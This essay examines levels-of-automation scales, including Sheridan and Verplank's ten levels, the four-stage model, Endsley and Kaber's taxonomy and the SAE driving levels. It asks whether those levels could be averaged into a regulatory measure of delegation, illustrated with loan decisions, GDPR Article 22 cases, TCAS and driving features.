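# Levels-of-automation scales as graded measures of delegation

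## Why grade delegation, and what a regulator would need from a scale

A levels-of-automation scale is an ordered list of ways to divide a task between a person and a machine. The person does everything at the lowest level, and the machine does everything at the highest. The levels between describe shared work, such as a machine proposing an action and a person approving it. Specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have written many such scales. The best known are Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank's ten levels (1978); the model in Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens's *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (2000), which grades four stages of a task separately; and the driving levels in J3016, a standard from the engineering society SAE International.

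All of these scales grade delegation, which means letting a machine perform all or part of a decision or action that a person would otherwise perform. Parasuraman and colleagues offered their model to help designers decide which functions to automate "and to what extent". A regulator might instead want to use the levels to add up how much a company or an industry has delegated, and then cap, tax or publish that amount. It is much less clear whether the levels can be added up in this way.

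### One loan, three arrangements

Suppose a bank receives an application for a €20,000 loan. Its software might rank the possible answers (grant, grant at a higher rate, refuse) for a loan officer to choose from. The software might instead issue a refusal that takes effect at five o'clock unless the officer vetoes it. Or it might refuse the application without notifying anyone at the bank.

No yes-or-no definition of "automated" can distinguish all three arrangements, because it allows only two answers. If the word means that software takes part, all three decisions are automated. If it means that no person takes part, only the silent refusal is automated. The other two are then classed together, even though an officer who weighs a ranked list does much of the deciding and an officer with a veto may, on an ordinary day, do none of it.

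Official definitions can also treat automation as all or nothing. The FAA's *Automation*, a chapter of the US aviation regulator's 2003 design standard, defines automation as the independent accomplishment of a function that a human formerly carried out. Yet the same chapter requires designers to give users an active role "regardless of the level of automation being employed", which only makes sense if automation comes in degrees.

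A yes-or-no answer is enough for some purposes, such as establishing whether an applicant whom a bank has turned down has a right to a human review. A cap, a tax or an annual statistic needs an amount. The obvious one is a count of the decisions that software makes with no person involved. Everyone understands that count, but it misses differences in how much people are involved. A bank could add a veto button that nobody presses and report that its automated decisions had fallen to zero. Another bank could move its whole loan book from ranked lists to refusals that stand unless vetoed, and report no change.

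### The all-or-nothing test in European law

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, draws such a line around decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Companies may not make these decisions unless a contract makes them necessary, a law authorises them or the person has explicitly consented. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces the idea to a French law of 1978 that barred courts from assessing human behaviour solely by automated processing.

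Whether Article 22 applies depends mostly on the word "solely". The EU's data protection authorities advised in 2017 that human involvement has to be meaningful, not a token review, so a decision still falls under Article 22 if a clerk simply approves every score. This advice is sensible, but it changes the question from whether a person was involved to how much that person did, and the answer still has to be yes or no.

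In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered a German case in which a lender had refused a loan after SCHUFA, a credit agency, supplied negative information about the applicant. SCHUFA argued that it only sent scores and that its customers made the decisions. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse "in almost all cases". The CJEU held that where a lender "draws strongly" on the score, producing the score is itself the automated decision. It reasoned that there would otherwise be a gap in protection, because the agency would escape the rules by having only prepared the decision, and the bank generally lacked the information to explain the score.

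The ruling closes the gap, but it sets no figure for "strongly". A bank that follows the score in 99 cases out of 100 presumably meets the threshold, but it is unclear whether 60 would be enough. The case also raises the question of whether the scoring and the refusal are one decision or two, a problem that any count of delegated decisions will face.

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined the ride-hailing company Uber €824,990,000 under Article 22 and the GDPR's duty to inform, according to *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a notice from the EDPB, the board of EU data protection authorities. The investigation covered 2018 to 2022. Uber's systems could automatically suspend drivers for suspected fraud or low ratings, and persistently low ratings could lead to permanent deactivation, according to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros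 over automated driver deactivations* (2026). The authority's deputy chair said that a human should have reviewed these decisions first. Uber said that its policies do include human reviews and that it would appeal, according to Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. Part of the dispute is therefore over whether humans were involved enough, and Article 22 has no terms for degrees of human involvement.

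Current reforms mostly concern what happens once a decision counts as automated. Rijo explains that British law has permitted significant automated decisions since February 2026, subject to safeguards, except where they involve sensitive data such as health records. In the EU, Article 22 has been read as a prohibition that applies without anyone having to invoke it, and the Commission tried to change that reading. In March 2026, a draft from the Council, where the member states' governments negotiate, appeared to drop the Commission's changes to the article, according to the digital rights network EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The governments settled their negotiating position in October, and White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that talks with the other EU institutions were still to come.

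### From Fitts's list to graded scales

Engineers also started from a yes-or-no question. Function allocation means deciding which parts of a job a person should do and which a machine should do. Its founding text, *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Frick and colleagues, 1951), lists eleven statements about what humans or machines do better. Six favour humans, for abilities such as detecting faint lights and sounds, improvising, reasoning inductively and exercising judgment. The other five favour machines, for abilities such as responding quickly and forcefully, performing routine repetitive tasks and doing many things at once.

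De Winter and Dodou (2011) point out in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* that the Fitts list, read literally, means that a designer should give each function to the human or the machine, whichever performs it better. They defend the list as a good approximation, though they record that Fitts called the effort "trivial and somewhat misleading" in 1962. Some of the entries have also dated badly. In 1951, Fitts and his colleagues wrote that nobody had built a machine capable of inductive reasoning, though they said they could not foresee what later machines would do. By 2011, de Winter and Dodou could cite machine learning as a counterexample.

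In a less famous passage a few pages before the list, Fitts and colleagues describe four possible control systems according to "the degree of human participation". They range from fully automatic control, through automatic control with a human monitor and semi-automatic control in which people perform the critical functions, to human control with better displays and computers. This is effectively a graded scale, but Fitts and colleagues meant it only to illustrate the range of possibilities, and later literature took up the list instead. As late as 1999, Endsley and Kaber wrote in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* that researchers had traditionally treated allocation as binary and that intermediate levels were a more recent idea.

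Besides adding steps, the shift to levels gives a regulator descriptions that keep their meaning as technology changes. Fitts's list is about who *should* do a task, so its entries go out of date whenever machines improve. A level describes who *does* the task, so "the software acts unless the officer vetoes" means the same thing whether the software is a 1990s scorecard or a 2026 language model.

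### The delegation quantity

To turn levels into one number, a regulator could take a weighted average:

$$D = \frac{\sum_i w_i \, s(l_i)}{\sum_i w_i}$$

$D$ is the delegation quantity, and $i$ indexes the decisions the regulator is examining. Each decision has a level $l_i$ on the scale, a score $s(l_i)$ between 0 and 1 assigned to that level, and a weight $w_i$ for how much the decision matters. Dividing by the sum of the weights keeps $D$ between 0 and 1.

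A toy scale for loan decisions could have four levels: (1) a loan officer decides without software, (2) the software ranks the answers and the officer picks one, (3) the software acts unless vetoed, and (4) the software acts without notifying anyone. The levels have evenly spaced scores of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. In this example, a bank makes three loan decisions, and the regulator weights each by the size of the loan in thousands of euros.

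| Loan | Level $l_i$ | Score $s(l_i)$ | Weight $w_i$ | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €10,000 | 4 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| €30,000 | 3 | 2/3 | 30 | 20 |
| €60,000 | 2 | 1/3 | 60 | 20 |
| Total | | | 100 | 50 |

So $D$ = 50/100 = 0.50. With equal weights it would be 0.67, because the small loan, which the bank has delegated completely, would count as much as the large one. The choice of scores matters just as much. Someone who thinks a ranked list hardly delegates anything might prefer 0, 0.1, 0.5 and 1, which would give (10 + 15 + 6)/100 = 0.31 for the same three loans, even though the bank has changed nothing. Different scores can even change which of two banks scores higher.

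The plain count is a special case of this formula. If the top level scores 1 and every level below it scores 0, $D$ is the share of lending that software handles alone, here 0.10. A regulator who falls back on the count is therefore still choosing scores, and rather extreme ones, because a veto that nobody uses gets the same score as an officer working unaided.

Because $D$ is an average, a bank that doubles its lending with the same mix of arrangements keeps the same $D$. That suits a cap on the *share* of delegated decisions. A tax on the total amount of delegation would use only the numerator, which is 50 in the example and would rise to 100 if lending doubled.

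### What kind of number a level is

Whether levels can be averaged depends on what their numbers mean. The standard vocabulary for this comes from *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, by the Harvard psychologist Stevens (1946). He was responding to a British committee that had failed to agree after seven years on whether human sensation can be measured. Stevens defined measurement broadly as assigning numerals to things according to rules, and he classified scales by how much information the numerals carry under those rules.

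| Scale | What the numbers carry | Everyday example | Harmless changes | Statistics it adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Names only | Football shirt numbers | Swapping any labels | Number of cases, most common value |
| Ordinal | Also order | Hardness of minerals | Any relabelling that keeps the order | Median, percentiles |
| Interval | Also equal distances | Temperature in Celsius | Multiplying by a positive constant, adding a constant | Mean, standard deviation |
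| Ratio | Also a true zero | Length, a count of eggs | Multiplying by a positive constant | Standard deviation as a share of the mean |

Under the test in the fourth column, a statistic suits a scale if it still holds after every change that preserves the scale's information. Celsius and Fahrenheit record the same temperatures, and a week's average in one converts correctly into the average in the other. Ratios change in the conversion, since the number doubles from 10°C to 20°C but only rises from 50 to 68 in Fahrenheit.

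The test can be applied to the three loans, which are at levels 2, 3 and 4. Their median and mean are both 3, the level of the €30,000 loan. If the levels carry only order, renaming level 4 as level 40 loses nothing. The median is still 3, but the mean rises to 15, which is not the level of any of the loans.

Stevens was less strict about this than his reputation suggests. He held that means of ordinal data are strictly improper, and that they err to the extent that the steps are unequal in size, but he granted that using them often leads to fruitful results and saw little point in outlawing the practice. He also revised his classification slightly. In 1946 he placed rank-order correlation, a measure of how far two rankings agree, under interval scales, but his 1959 table, which *S. S. Stevens Revisited* reproduces, lists it under ordinal ones. Statisticians have long objected to using the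 types to decide which statistics are allowed, and Velleman and Wilkinson renewed that objection in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*.

A regulator has less room for this kind of tolerance than a researcher, who can publish a correction if an average turns out to be misleading. If a tax depends on the scale, companies that owe it will go to court over the distances between its levels.

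The level numbers on the toy scale are ordinal. The words "acts unless vetoed" don't determine how far that level is from a ranked list, so whoever chooses the scores has to set the distances. Averaging the scores requires that equal gaps between them stand for equal amounts of delegation. To charge one bank twice as much as another because its $D$ is twice as high, the regulator also needs a true zero. A decision with no machine involved is a natural zero, but even an officer who decides "without software" probably uses a credit score that software computed.

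### Four requirements

For $D$ to be usable, then, a regulator would need four things.

People have to be able to tell the levels apart. For example, software might rank three answers, highlight the top one and carry it out if the officer hasn't clicked within an hour. Because this software both ranks options and acts unless vetoed, a scale that allows either classification lets the bank choose $l_i$.

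Raters have to agree. Two inspectors who visit the same bank should assign the same levels, or $D$ will partly depend on which inspector visited. Good definitions help, but the only real check is to have several people rate the same systems independently and compare the results.

Someone has to be able to defend the scores to a hostile lawyer and explain, for example, why a veto arrangement earns 2/3 and not 1/2. The weights need defending too, but for those a regulator can start from euros lent or people affected, while delegation has no ready-made unit.

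Finally, the stated level has to match what people do. Suppose a bank declares level 3 because officers may veto any refusal, but each officer has only eight seconds per file. Fitts and colleagues warned in 1951 that people are generally poor at monitoring automatic machines, and an officer who watches refusals scroll past all day is doing that kind of monitoring. Documents alone are unlikely to show whether the stated level is accurate, since two banks with the same software and manual can differ greatly in how often anyone reads a file before the refusal goes out.

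## The ten levels and the four-stage model

The ten levels first appeared as a table in a report on underwater robots, *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978). The report reviewed how people control teleoperators, which are machines with their own sensors and motors that a person operates from a distance. Sheridan and Verplank worked at MIT's Man-Machine Systems Laboratory under a US Navy contract. Their 188-page report covers underwater search, object recovery, control hardware, programming languages for mechanical arms and research on human operators.

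By then, divers were close to the maximum depth at which they could work safely, and nobody could build a robot that would do varied undersea jobs alone. That left supervisory control, in which a computer runs the machine for short stretches while a person watches, gives instructions and steps in when necessary. For example, an operator might tell an arm to unscrew a nut, and the computer would keep turning the nut until it came free. A designer of such a system needs a way to describe how much of the job the computer does.

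Sheridan and Verplank's table described a single elementary decision rather than a whole vehicle or mission. Beside a short description of each level, it had one column for the human's functions and another for the computer's, with arrows between them. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) lists the verbs that Sheridan and Verplank assigned to one side or the other: "gets", "selects", "starts", "approves" and "tells". The levels differ in which party gets the options, selects an action, approves it if approval is needed, starts it, and tells the other what happened.

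### One loan application at ten levels

Most people now encounter the scale as a plain list. Sheridan published a simplified version in 1992, and Parasuraman and colleagues published a similar one in 2000. The middle column of the table below closely follows the 2000 wording, and the right-hand column applies each level to the €20,000 loan application.

| Level | The computer... | The loan application |
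|---|---|---|
| 1 | offers no assistance, so the human takes all decisions and actions | The officer reads the file, decides and writes the letter |
| 2 | offers a complete set of alternatives | Software lists every answer the bank could give, with every rate and repayment period |
| 3 | narrows the selection down to a few | Software cuts the list to three answers |
| 4 | suggests one alternative | Software recommends a refusal, and the officer writes whatever letter seems right |
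| 5 | executes that suggestion if the human approves | Software sends the refusal once the officer clicks "approve" |
| 6 | allows the human a restricted time to veto before automatic execution | Software sends the refusal at five o'clock unless the officer stops it |
| 7 | executes automatically, then necessarily informs the human | Software sends the refusal and notifies the officer |
| 8 | informs the human only if asked | Software sends the refusal, and the officer can look it up |
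| 9 | informs the human only if it, the computer, decides to | Software sends the refusal and notifies the officer only if it classes the case as unusual |
| 10 | decides everything and acts autonomously, ignoring the human | Software handles the application from start to finish and reports to nobody |

Up to level 4, the software affects only which options the officer sees. A complete list takes very little of the decision away from the officer, but a list of three takes more, because the officer may never think of an option the list leaves out.

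The scale is less clear about what an officer sees at level 4. *Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, 2003) reproduces Sheridan's 1992 wording, in which the levels are fragments of one long sentence joined by "and" and "or". Read as part of that sentence, level 4 means that the computer offers a complete set of actions and then suggests one, but read as a separate entry, it could equally describe a computer that shows one option and hides the rest. An officer who sees all the answers with one starred is in a much better position to disagree than one who sees only the word "refuse".

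Levels 5 and 6 are about permission. The officer authorises the refusal at both levels 4 and 5, but at level 5 the software sends the letter. At level 6, the officer no longer has to approve the refusal explicitly, because silence counts as consent. This is probably the biggest step on the scale for an applicant whose loan officer is busy that afternoon.

At levels 7 to 9, the same software turns down the same applicant at the same moment, and the levels differ only in what the officer learns afterwards. Level 10 is hard to tell apart from a level 9 system that happens never to report anything. Sheridan and Verplank's original version made the distinction clearer, because at their level 10 the computer also decided whether to do the job at all.

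The single number therefore depends on at least four things: who produces the options, who carries out the action, whose consent it needs and who hears about it. These often change together, but they don't have to. Suppose one bank's software refuses applications by itself and immediately sends the full file to an officer, who can reopen the case. At another bank, an officer must approve every refusal but sees only the applicant's name and the recommendation. The first bank is at level 7 and the second at level 5, but it is far from obvious that the first has delegated more.

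The mixture also affects the delegation quantity $D$, the weighted average of level scores. If a regulator spaces the ten scores evenly from 0 to 1, each step adds 1/9, or about 0.11. A bank then raises its $D$ by the same amount whether it replaces approval with a veto (5 to 6) or stops notifying its officers of refusals and lets them look the cases up instead (7 to 8), though few people would think these changes equally large.

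### What the short list left out

At level 1 of the short list, published in 2000, the computer does nothing. According to *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human-Computer Configurations* (2019), the lowest levels of the original scale instead have the human do everything up to the point where the computer carries out the decision. That made sense underwater, where nobody can move the arm by hand.

Unlike the 1978 table, the 2000 list has a true zero, which matters to a regulator who wants one. But the 2000 list has no level for a loan officer who decides alone and then has software send the letter. This was level 1 in the 1978 table. On the 2000 list, it is above level 1 because the computer acts, but below level 2 because the computer offers no alternatives.

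PetroWiki's *Levels of automation*, a page in an oil-industry reference work, presents a revised, eight-level form of Sheridan and Verplank's scale. It keeps the 1978 starting point and separates a human who asks the computer for options from a computer that offers them unprompted, a distinction missing from the 2000 list. Its top level covers everything beyond "informs human". A company that reports "level 8 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale" could mean software that answers when an officer asks, or software that does everything autonomously.

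The larger loss, as Johnson, Bradshaw and Feltovich point out, is the original's pair of columns with the arrows between them. The 2000 list describes what the computer does (it offers, narrows, suggests, executes, informs) and leaves the reader to infer most of the human's work. An inspector could have used the original almost as a checklist, to check whether the officer gets the options and selects one. With the short list, an inspector could confirm that the software "suggests one alternative" without learning what the officer does with it.

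Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published descriptions of the levels "more seriously than were expected", as quoted in Shneiderman's *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020). He later explained that he never intended the levels as "a prescription for designing automation", according to Canellas and Haga (2020), who criticise the use of levels for automated vehicles. A regulator who adopted the levels as a unit of account would depart much further from his intent than a designer who treated them as a prescription.

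### Four stages, each with its own level

The officer who decides alone and lets software send the letter is easy to describe with two numbers, a low one for deciding and a high one for acting. The National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) took a similar approach, proposing two scales in addition to the existing one for decisions, one of them for how far machines acquire and integrate information.

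Two years later, Parasuraman and colleagues divided a task into four stages, based on a simple account of how people process information. A person senses something, interprets it, chooses a response and carries it out. The corresponding stages for a system are acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting. Each stage can have any level from fully manual to fully automatic, and the four levels together form the system's profile.

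Acquiring information covers sensing and recording data. Radar does this for a pilot, and a more automated system might also highlight or filter some of the data. Inagaki gives the example of an aircraft engine catching fire during take-off. The sensors detect the fire, but the system may hold back the fire bell until the aircraft has climbed to, say, 400 feet. The crew still makes every decision about the engine, but for some seconds the designers' filter limits what the crew knows. A scale that covered only decisions would miss this.

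Analysis means drawing inferences, such as predictions, from the data. A laptop that estimates its remaining battery life does this, and so does a cockpit display that colours terrain red, amber or green by its height relative to the aircraft.

The ten levels fit the decision stage best. Inagaki places an expert system, a program that imitates a specialist's reasoning, at level 2 or 3 if it presents several possible diagnoses with a degree of belief for each. He places it at level 4 if it shows only the most likely diagnosis.

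Acting means carrying out the choice. Parasuraman and colleagues illustrated this with a photocopier, an example Inagaki repeats. Someone who needs five copies of a ten-page document can have the machine sort and staple them, staple them by hand after the machine sorts them, or do both by hand. The same machine offers three levels of action automation, and the user picks one each time.

The model lists specific levels for only one of its four stages. Its ten-level table is titled "Levels of Automation of Decision and Action Selection", as MITRE's *Automation in Aviation* records, and the wording suits that stage. For the other stages, Parasuraman and colleagues describe only a range from low to high. The table's levels don't all carry over to these stages. For example, "allows the human a restricted time to veto" has no clear meaning for a radar. Later users therefore had to define the missing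 levels themselves. *Not all or nothing, not all the same*, an article about classifying automation in practice, describes how a project within SESAR, Europe's air traffic modernisation programme, adopted the model and defined separate levels for each function.

### Choosing the levels

Most of the model concerns how to choose the levels. A designer picks a provisional level for each stage and then evaluates it, primarily by how it would affect the performance of the people who work with the system. The criteria include mental workload, situation awareness (a person's grasp of what is happening and what will happen next), complacency and loss of skill. If a high level of decision automation would leave operators unable to take over, the designer should try a lower one.

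The designer then evaluates the levels that pass this check against secondary criteria, such as the automation's reliability and the consequences of a wrong decision or action. The designer may have to repeat the process, since an unreliable analysis system changes how much workload it saves.

Parasuraman and colleagues call the result an objective basis for these choices, but they state that the model does not prescribe what a designer should automate. Two designers could reasonably disagree about how much loss of skill to accept for a given reduction in work, and the model provides no way to resolve that disagreement.

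The criteria also do not treat a higher level as worse. In one of Inagaki's examples, more automation might have saved lives. In 1995 the pilots of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, reacted immediately to a warning that they were about to hit the ground. They applied maximum thrust but did not retract the speed brake, which they had extended earlier to descend, and the aircraft crashed. Inagaki argues that a mechanism that retracted the brake automatically could have prevented this, and that it is hard to imagine a pilot wanting the brake and maximum thrust together. A cap on $D$ would count such a mechanism against the airline that installed it. The stage-by-level model helps to describe delegation, but it gives a regulator no reason to think that less delegation is safer.

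### A profile for a collision-avoidance system

The traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS) tells pilots how to avoid another aircraft that comes too close. Inagaki rates it at two stages, deciding and acting. The ratings below for the other two stages are one plausible way to complete the profile.

| Stage | What TCAS does | Level | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Picks up signals from nearby aircraft and displays their positions | 7 | It works automatically, then informs the pilots |
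| Analysing it | Calculates whether a collision is likely and alerts the pilots if so | 9 | It raises the alert only when its own calculation calls for one |
| Deciding | Advises one manoeuvre, such as "climb, climb, climb" | 4 | It suggests one action, which pilots may reject |
| Acting | Leaves the manoeuvre to the pilots | 4 | It has no mechanism for starting the manoeuvre |

Of these ratings, only the 4 for deciding is reasonably secure. Pilots should begin the advised manoeuvre within five seconds, but Inagaki notes that they may disregard the advice when they are definitely sure it is wrong. His 4 for acting is more debatable, because the pilots do all of the flying and a rater who looked at this stage alone could just as well give it a 1. Inagaki seems to treat level 4 as the highest level at which the human still carries out the action. That is true of the list as a whole, but it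 is a poor measure of how much of the acting TCAS does.

The ratings for acquiring and analysing information rely on wording that describes decisions and fits data only loosely. Someone who thinks the traffic display already shows pilots most of what they need might rate analysis at 7 rather than 9, and the wording of the 2000 list would not prove either rating wrong.

Still, the profile is more informative than any single level. It shows that TCAS does nearly all of the watching and calculating and none of the flying. The mean of its four levels is 6, which would wrongly describe TCAS as a machine that acts unless someone vetoes it.

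A profile also helps with the SCHUFA case. In the model's terms, the credit agency claimed to automate the first two stages and leave the third to its customers. A regulator using profiles could record a high level for the agency's analysis and a separate level for the lender's own procedure, without having to choose one company as the place where the decision happened. The regulator would still have to find out how often the lender departs from the score.

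Profiles can also change during use. Inagaki describes how pilots usually handle both steering and vertical control themselves during take-off, may hand vertical control to the automation while climbing, often hand over both while cruising, and may take either back for the descent. The formula for $D$ can accommodate these changes because it assigns a level to each decision rather than to each machine, but tracking them requires much more record-keeping. A bank whose software acts alone at weekends and asks for approval on weekdays would need to log which arrangement applied to each loan.

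### Endsley and Kaber's ten levels

Mica Endsley and David Kaber built a different ten-level scale in the 1990s. They were concerned about operators who are "out of the loop", watching while a machine does the controlling. Endsley and Kaber argue that such operators notice problems more slowly, trust the machine too much and lose the skills they need when it fails. One of their examples is the 1987 crash of a Northwest Airlines MD-80 at Detroit. The crew had not set the flaps and slats correctly for take-off, and the warning system they relied on did not work. Endsley and Kaber hoped that intermediate levels of automation would keep people involved enough to avoid such failures, and tested all ten levels on students in a simulated control task.

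The scale was designed for several fields, including piloting, air traffic control, manufacturing and teleoperation, where people handle competing tasks with little time. It assigns each of four functions to the human (H), the computer (C) or both (H+C). Monitoring means scanning displays to see what state the system is in, generating means formulating options, selecting means choosing one, and implementing means carrying it out.

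| Level | Monitoring | Generating | Selecting | Implementing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual Control | H | H | H | H |
| 2. Action Support | H+C | H | H | H+C |
| 3. Batch Processing | H+C | H | H | C |
| 4. Shared Control | H+C | H+C | H | H+C |
| 5. Decision Support | H+C | H+C | H | C |
| 6. Blended Decision Making | H+C | H+C | H+C | C |
| 7. Rigid System | H+C | C | H | C |
| 8. Automated Decision Making | H+C | H+C | C | C |
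| 9. Supervisory Control | H+C | C | C | C |
| 10. Full Automation | C | C | C | C |

This table states what the human does at every level, which restores some of what the 2000 list dropped. The officer who decides alone and has software send the letter now clearly fits under Batch Processing. An autopilot that holds the heading the pilot sets works in much the same way.

The four functions resemble the four stages of the 2000 model, but Endsley and Kaber have no separate function for analysis, and they split what Parasuraman and colleagues treat as one decision stage into generating options and selecting among them. The stage-by-level model lets the four levels vary independently and produces a profile, whereas Endsley and Kaber picked ten combinations and numbered them. Three possible allocations for each of four functions give 3⁴ = 81 combinations, so 71 have no number. One of these is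 a system in which the computer monitors alone and the human does everything else, which is roughly how a smoke alarm works.

Three of the nine steps up the scale return part of a function to the human. Implementing goes from the computer alone to being shared between Batch Processing and Shared Control. Selecting returns to the human between Blended Decision Making and Rigid System. Generating becomes shared again between Rigid System and Automated Decision Making. Each time, the computer takes on more of another function, so the order depends on a judgment about which function matters more. Ranking Rigid System above Blended Decision Making, for instance, reflects a judgment that people lose more by being unable to devise options than they gain by making the final choice alone.

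### Two banks in opposite orders

That judgment matters when comparing the two scales. Suppose software at Bank A recommends an answer to each loan application and sends it if the officer approves. The officer can also substitute another answer, including one the software did not generate. At Bank B, the software draws up three possible offers, the officer must choose one, and the software sends it.

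On the 2000 list, Bank A is at level 5, because the computer executes its suggestion if the human approves. Bank B fits best at level 3, where the computer narrows the selection to a few and the human picks. In Endsley and Kaber's taxonomy, Bank A is an example of Blended Decision Making, at level 6, since officer and software share both generating and selecting. Bank B is a Rigid System, at level 7. With evenly spaced scores the comparison looks like this:

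| | Ten levels (2000 wording) | Score | Endsley and Kaber | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank A: approve or replace | 5 | 0.44 | 6 | 0.56 |
| Bank B: choose from three | 3 | 0.22 | 7 | 0.67 |

Bank A has delegated twice as much as Bank B on the first scale but less than Bank B on the second. The 2000 list gives more weight to the computer making its own recommendation, while Endsley and Kaber give more weight to the officer's freedom to come up with an alternative. Both views are defensible, but if a tax depended on $D$, the regulator's choice of scale would determine which bank paid the higher rate.

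The scales also differ in which distinctions they treat as separate levels. A refusal that takes effect at five o'clock unless the officer vetoes it is level 6 on the 2000 list, and a refusal that the officer hears about afterwards is level 7. In Endsley and Kaber's taxonomy, both appear to be level 9, Supervisory Control, because the software generates the options, selects one and implements it, while the officer shares only the monitoring. A bank that abolished the veto would therefore stay at level 9, although its officers could no longer stop a refusal before it reached the applicant.

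## The SAE driving levels

SAE's J3016 standard covers only driving on public roads and defines its terms in much more detail than either of the ten-level scales. It has six levels, from no driving automation (Level 0) to full driving automation (Level 5).

The SAE levels derive mostly from a set that BASt, Germany's federal highway research institute, published in 2013. SAE's task force largely adopted that set, added a level for full automation and published the first edition of J3016 in January 2014. The current edition is SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), written jointly with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The British standards body lists the ISO/SAE version, which has the same title and year, as current but under review. Work on a successor began in August 2023, according to a project notice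 of the same title from DIN, the German standards body.

### Driving, fallback and domain

The *dynamic driving task* is everything a driver does from moment to moment to operate a vehicle in traffic. SAE International lists six parts: steering, controlling speed, watching for objects and events, responding to them, planning manoeuvres such as overtaking, and signalling to others. The task excludes choosing the destination, route and departure time.

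*Fallback* is the response when the driving system fails or leaves the conditions it was designed for. A person can either drive on manually or bring the car to a "minimal risk condition", a stable stop, preferably away from traffic. A system that performs the fallback has to reach such a stop by itself. The standard treats driving and fallback as separate abilities because software that drives well on a clear motorway may have no safe response when a sensor fails.

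Those conditions make up the *operational design domain*. They can include road types, weather, speeds, places and times of day. One of the standard's examples is a vehicle that works only on a particular military base, in daylight, at up to 25 miles per hour.

### Five questions

Five questions about a feature determine its level. A rater asks them in order and stops at the first answer that gives a level.

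| Question about the feature | Answer that settles the level |
|---|---|
| 1. Does it steer or control speed on a sustained basis? | No: Level 0 |
| 2. Does it do both at once? | No: Level 1 |
| 3. Does it also do all the watching and responding? | No: Level 2 |
| 4. Does it also perform the fallback whenever necessary? | No: Level 3 |
| 5. Does it work only within a limited domain? | Yes: Level 4. No: Level 5 |

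The answers also determine what the person in the driver's seat has to do. At Levels 0 to 2 that person is the driver and has to watch the road, even if the car is steering and braking. At Level 3 the person becomes a "fallback-ready user", who may stop watching but must respond when the system asks for help or when something obvious breaks. SAE International compares this to hearing a fire alarm, which people can do without monitoring it. At Levels 4 and 5 the person is a passenger and may sleep.

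### One car, five levels

The standard describes a car with four features, each at a different level. The table below shows them in use on an invented one-hour trip that starts with the driver doing everything.

| Part of the trip | Level | Reason | Minutes | Kilometres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local streets, no feature on | 0 | The driver does the whole driving task | 10 | 5 |
| Adaptive cruise control | 1 | The car controls its speed and the gap ahead, and the driver steers | 10 | 14 |
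| Highway assistance | 2 | The car steers and controls speed, and the driver watches the road | 18 | 35 |
| Traffic-jam feature | 3 | The car does all the driving but may ask the driver to take over | 18 | 5 |
| Automated valet parking | 4 | The car parks itself after the driver gets out, and handles its own failures | 4 | 1 |

A level applies to whichever feature is on at the time, not to the car as a whole. SAE International therefore advises against the phrase "automated vehicle" and recommends longer ones such as "Level 3 ADS-operated vehicle", where ADS stands for automated driving system.

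A feature's name doesn't determine its level either. A parking feature is at Level 1 if it steers while the driver works the pedals. It is at Level 2 if it steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver stands outside, holds down a button on the key and watches for obstacles. The valet feature in the table doesn't need anyone to watch.

To calculate the delegation quantity $D$ for this trip, a regulator would need a log of which feature was on and when. Unlike bank lending, driving does not come in separate decisions that an inspector can count, so the regulator would have to weight by something else, such as time or distance. The choice affects the result, because the car did all of the driving for 22 of the 60 minutes (37%) but only 6 of the 60 kilometres (10%).

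### Section 8.2: the manufacturer assigns the level

Under Section 8.2 of the standard, levels are "assigned, rather than measured" and reflect the manufacturer's design intent. SAE International gives the practical reason that nobody can specify a set of tests that would conclusively identify a feature's level.

A test may not show whether a driving feature is Level 3 or Level 4. Suppose an inspector sees a car pull over safely after each of 500 simulated failures. A Level 4 feature would do that, but a Level 3 feature might too, since a feature that performs the fallback in many situations is still Level 3 if it relies on a person in some others. The inspector would also need to know what the feature is designed to do in situations the test didn't cover, and the manufacturer's engineers are best placed to know that.

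A level therefore stays the same even when events on the road don't match it. A Level 5 feature does not automatically drop to Level 4 when it meets a road it cannot handle. Someone who falls asleep at the wheel while a Level 3 feature is driving is still the "fallback-ready user". A prototype that its manufacturer intends to be Level 4 counts as Level 4 during road tests, even if a test driver supervises it throughout.

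The rule on prototypes is disputed. Erik Stayton and Jack Stilgoe (2020), in *Technology and Society*, argue that a test vehicle that needs a backup driver can be "no higher than Level Three in practice". The 2021 text rules this reading out, but I expect most regulators would prefer it for measuring delegation. Although both count as Level 4, a prototype with an attentive test driver has taken over much less from people than a car with nobody at the wheel.

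SAE International expects manufacturers to explain a feature's abilities and limits to buyers, for example in the owner's manual. In *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026) looked at manuals for Level 2 systems from companies including Tesla, Ford, BMW and Nissan. The manuals used brand names such as Autopilot and ProPilot Assist instead of the SAE levels.

Under section 8.2, each $l_i$ in an average of levels would come from the company that the cap or tax would bind. Barbara Wendling, who chaired the J3016 committee, told SAE International's magazine editors in 2021 that a company that sold a Level 2 feature as Level 3 would risk serious liability, and that competitors would probably expose it. Those risks discourage companies from overstating a level, but a tax on delegation would give them a reason to understate it, for instance by calling a feature Level 2 and telling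 drivers to supervise it. Rivals would have less reason to object to an understated level.

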